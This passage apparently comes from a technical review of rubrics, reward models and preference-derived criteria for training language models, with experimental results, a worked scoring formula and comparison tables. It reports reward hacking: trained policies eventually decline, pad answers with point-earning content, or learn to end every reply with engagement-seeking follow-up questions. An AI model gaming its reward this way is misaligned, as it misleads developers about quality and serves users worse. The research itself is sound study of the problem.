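| Rubrics refined with one pair of excellent answers | 36.8% | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% |
| Rubrics refined with four pairs of excellent, varied answers | 39.7% | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% |

Better comparisons produced better rubrics in all four columns. In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics improved early and then declined. Those trained on the most refined rubrics kept their gains for much longer but eventually declined too, so refinement only delayed reward hacking.

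Even refined rubrics often failed to distinguish between strong answers. In 40.3% of pairs from Qwen3-8B, the initial rubrics gave a higher score to the answer that GPT-4.1 preferred. The refined rubrics did so in at most 49.2% of pairs. Ties count as errors, so these rates aren't directly comparable with guessing. On pairs from the weaker base model, accuracy ranged from 66.2% to 69.8%.

GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and also judged which answers won. Zhang and colleagues used the same model for both roles so that differences between two models' preferences would not affect the comparison, but the win rates therefore measure agreement with GPT-4.1. The HealthBench gains offer some outside support, although Mahmoud and colleagues found that HealthBench scores can rise while judges without a rubric rate the answers lower.

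The main results from Zhang and colleagues (International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026) compare one rubric with another, or with imitation, and don't include a reward model. In a separate test, they found that adding 5,000 answers from other models to a reward model's training data did not make the reward model better at guiding the policy. They acknowledge that others have trained successful reward models on up to 20 million samples. The test supports using rubrics when preference data are scarce, as they often are in specialised fields.

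Their method adds up the scores on the criteria, which they concede is not the best way to combine them. They cite *Rubrics as Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Gunjal and colleagues on training in science and health, as an example where the verifier itself combines the criteria into an overall score.

None of these experiments held everything except the scoring method equal.

| Comparison | Training data | Scoring model | Answer length |
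|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist and reward models | Same prompts, but different pairs kept for training | Different | Not matched in training |
| Checklist and the same judge without one | Same prompts | Same, but with added programs for the checklist | Not matched in training |
| C2 and a judge without rubrics | Same preferences, with added rubrics for C2 | Same base model, trained differently | Controlled in the AlpacaEval results |
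| Refined and initial rubrics | Same prompts, but refinement used answers from stronger models | Same | Not matched in training |

A cleaner experiment would build a reward model and a rubric from the same preferences and base model, then train several policies on each with different random seeds. Judges who had seen neither scorer would then compare answers of similar length.

### Learning criteria from preferences

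Several methods fall between rubrics and reward models because they derive written criteria from people's choices. In Inverse Constitutional AI, a language model proposes principles that might explain a set of recorded choices, and the method keeps the principles that best reproduce those choices. Auto-Rubric derives a fixed core set of criteria for each subject area. Rubric-ARM alternates between training a model that proposes criteria and training a judge that applies them.

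Online Rubrics Elicitation derives new criteria during training by comparing the current policy's answers with those of a reference policy. In principle, this could catch a fault such as padding that appears only after training begins, but only if the model making the comparison identifies the padding as a fault.

The method in *Support Vector Rubrics* shows in detail how preferences can become criteria:

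1. A language model reads a prompt and two answers, knowing which one was preferred. It proposes two to six criteria that the preferred answer satisfies better.
2. The system merges similar criteria into a shared bank.
3. A judge applies criteria from the bank to both answers in each pair. A criterion contributes 1 point if only the preferred answer passes, −1 if only the rejected answer passes, and 0 otherwise. The judge also says which answer is better on that criterion, which adds or subtracts 0.25.
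4. Training sets a weight for each criterion and teaches a small neural network to select criteria from the words in the prompt.
5. The system removes criteria that are redundant or have little effect, then finds pairs that the remaining criteria rank wrongly or only narrowly get right.
6. For each of these difficult pairs, a language model writes a plausible but worse answer. The system derives more criteria from the difficult examples and repeats the process, for three rounds in total.

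To score a new pair, the network selects six criteria from the prompt alone, before the judge reads the answers. If $\alpha_i(x)$ is how relevant the network considers criterion $i$ to prompt $x$, $w_i$ is the criterion's general weight and $z_i$ is the judge's result from step 3, the preferred answer's lead is

$$F = \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,w_i\,z_i$$

Suppose a user asks for exactly five book recommendations. A criterion about the number of items has a combined weight of 0.8, and one about a friendly tone has a weight of 0.3. The preferred answer lists five books and the other lists seven, so the item criterion contributes $0.8 \times 1.25 = 1$. Both answers are friendly enough to pass, but the other answer is friendlier, so the tone criterion contributes $0.3 \times (-0.25) = -0.075$. The preferred answer therefore scores 0.925 higher.

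Training minimises $\log(1 + e^{-F})$ plus a penalty for selecting similar criteria. The first term is the standard loss for a reward model, with $F$ in place of the difference between two rewards. The method is therefore a reward model whose inputs are a judge's verdicts on written criteria. Like any reward model, it learns which differences predict the recorded choices, whether or not those differences make an answer better.

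Asking what makes an answer good, instead of asking for criteria that distinguish two answers, lowered RubricBench accuracy from 82.8% to 73.5%. Giving the six selected criteria equal weights lowered it further, to 64.3%. Dawes found that equal weights often work well, but only for predictors already chosen for their usefulness. Here the network often rates only a few criteria as relevant, and the system fills the remaining places with criteria chosen for variety. With equal weights, those extra criteria can outweigh the useful ones.

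### Finding and deleting inherited biases

Learned criteria inherit surface preferences from the data. Of the 159 criteria about code, 118 concern format, because the recorded preferences for code often depended on its presentation. One highly weighted criterion checks whether the code is inside a marked Python block. Another, for chat, rewards a follow-up question that encourages the user to keep talking. Such questions may please some users, but a policy trained on this criterion could end every answer with one.

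These biases are much easier to find in written criteria than in a reward model. Someone could read the bank's 1,024 criteria, at about 15 words each, in roughly an hour and immediately delete the one about follow-up questions. With a reward model, they would first have to suspect the preference and design a test for it, or use an automated method such as the one Movva and colleagues applied to preference data.

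Deleting a criterion may not remove the preference behind it. If the developer refits the weights to the same choices, related criteria about a friendly or engaging tone could gain weight. The judge may also favour friendly answers when it applies criteria that don't mention tone. Sun and colleagues did not test whether having a person delete suspect criteria from the bank helps.

Reading the bank also won't reveal everything missing from it. In one RubricBench example, a user asked for a polished version of a personal introduction. The learned criteria scored a neat list of suggestions above the rewritten introduction, because none of them checked whether the answer had done the task. The human-written rubric included that check and scored the rewritten introduction higher.

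Human-written rubrics and learned criteria made different mistakes. When a user asked for a short, polite email, the human rubric favoured a longer reply with topics the user hadn't asked for, while the learned criteria favoured the concise one. Across RubricBench, the learned criteria alone were right on 152 pairs, the human rubrics alone were right on 155, and both were wrong on 42, compared with about 33 if their errors were independent. A developer could use disagreements between the two to find pairs that a person should check.

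### Assumptions, inspection and failure

| | Rubric written in advance | Reward model | Criteria learned from preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it assumes | The author knows what a good answer needs, and the verifier can detect it | The recorded choices reflect quality and resemble the choices it will have to predict | The choices reflect quality, and a language model can put the reasons into words |
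| Who can inspect it | Anyone can read the criteria, but experts may have to check the facts | Mainly researchers who can run tests on the model | Anyone can read the criteria, but the network that selects them is harder to inspect |
| What it tends to leave out | Problems the author didn't anticipate | Errors that raters missed and cases that are rare in the data | The same errors and rare cases, plus reasons that are hard to express |
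| How it tends to fail | The policy adds content that earns points without improving the answer | The policy exaggerates features that raters or the training data favoured | The system turns a bias in the choices into a written rule |

A written rubric can include a requirement even if raters would never notice its absence, which matters for rare dangers. On RubricBench's safety pairs, human-written rubrics reached 92.5%, compared with 83.8% for the learned criteria and 77.5% for the reward model. A reward model can respond to qualities that nobody managed to write down, which may explain why it did well in general chat. But it can also respond to irrelevant features, and its score doesn't show which kind affected it.
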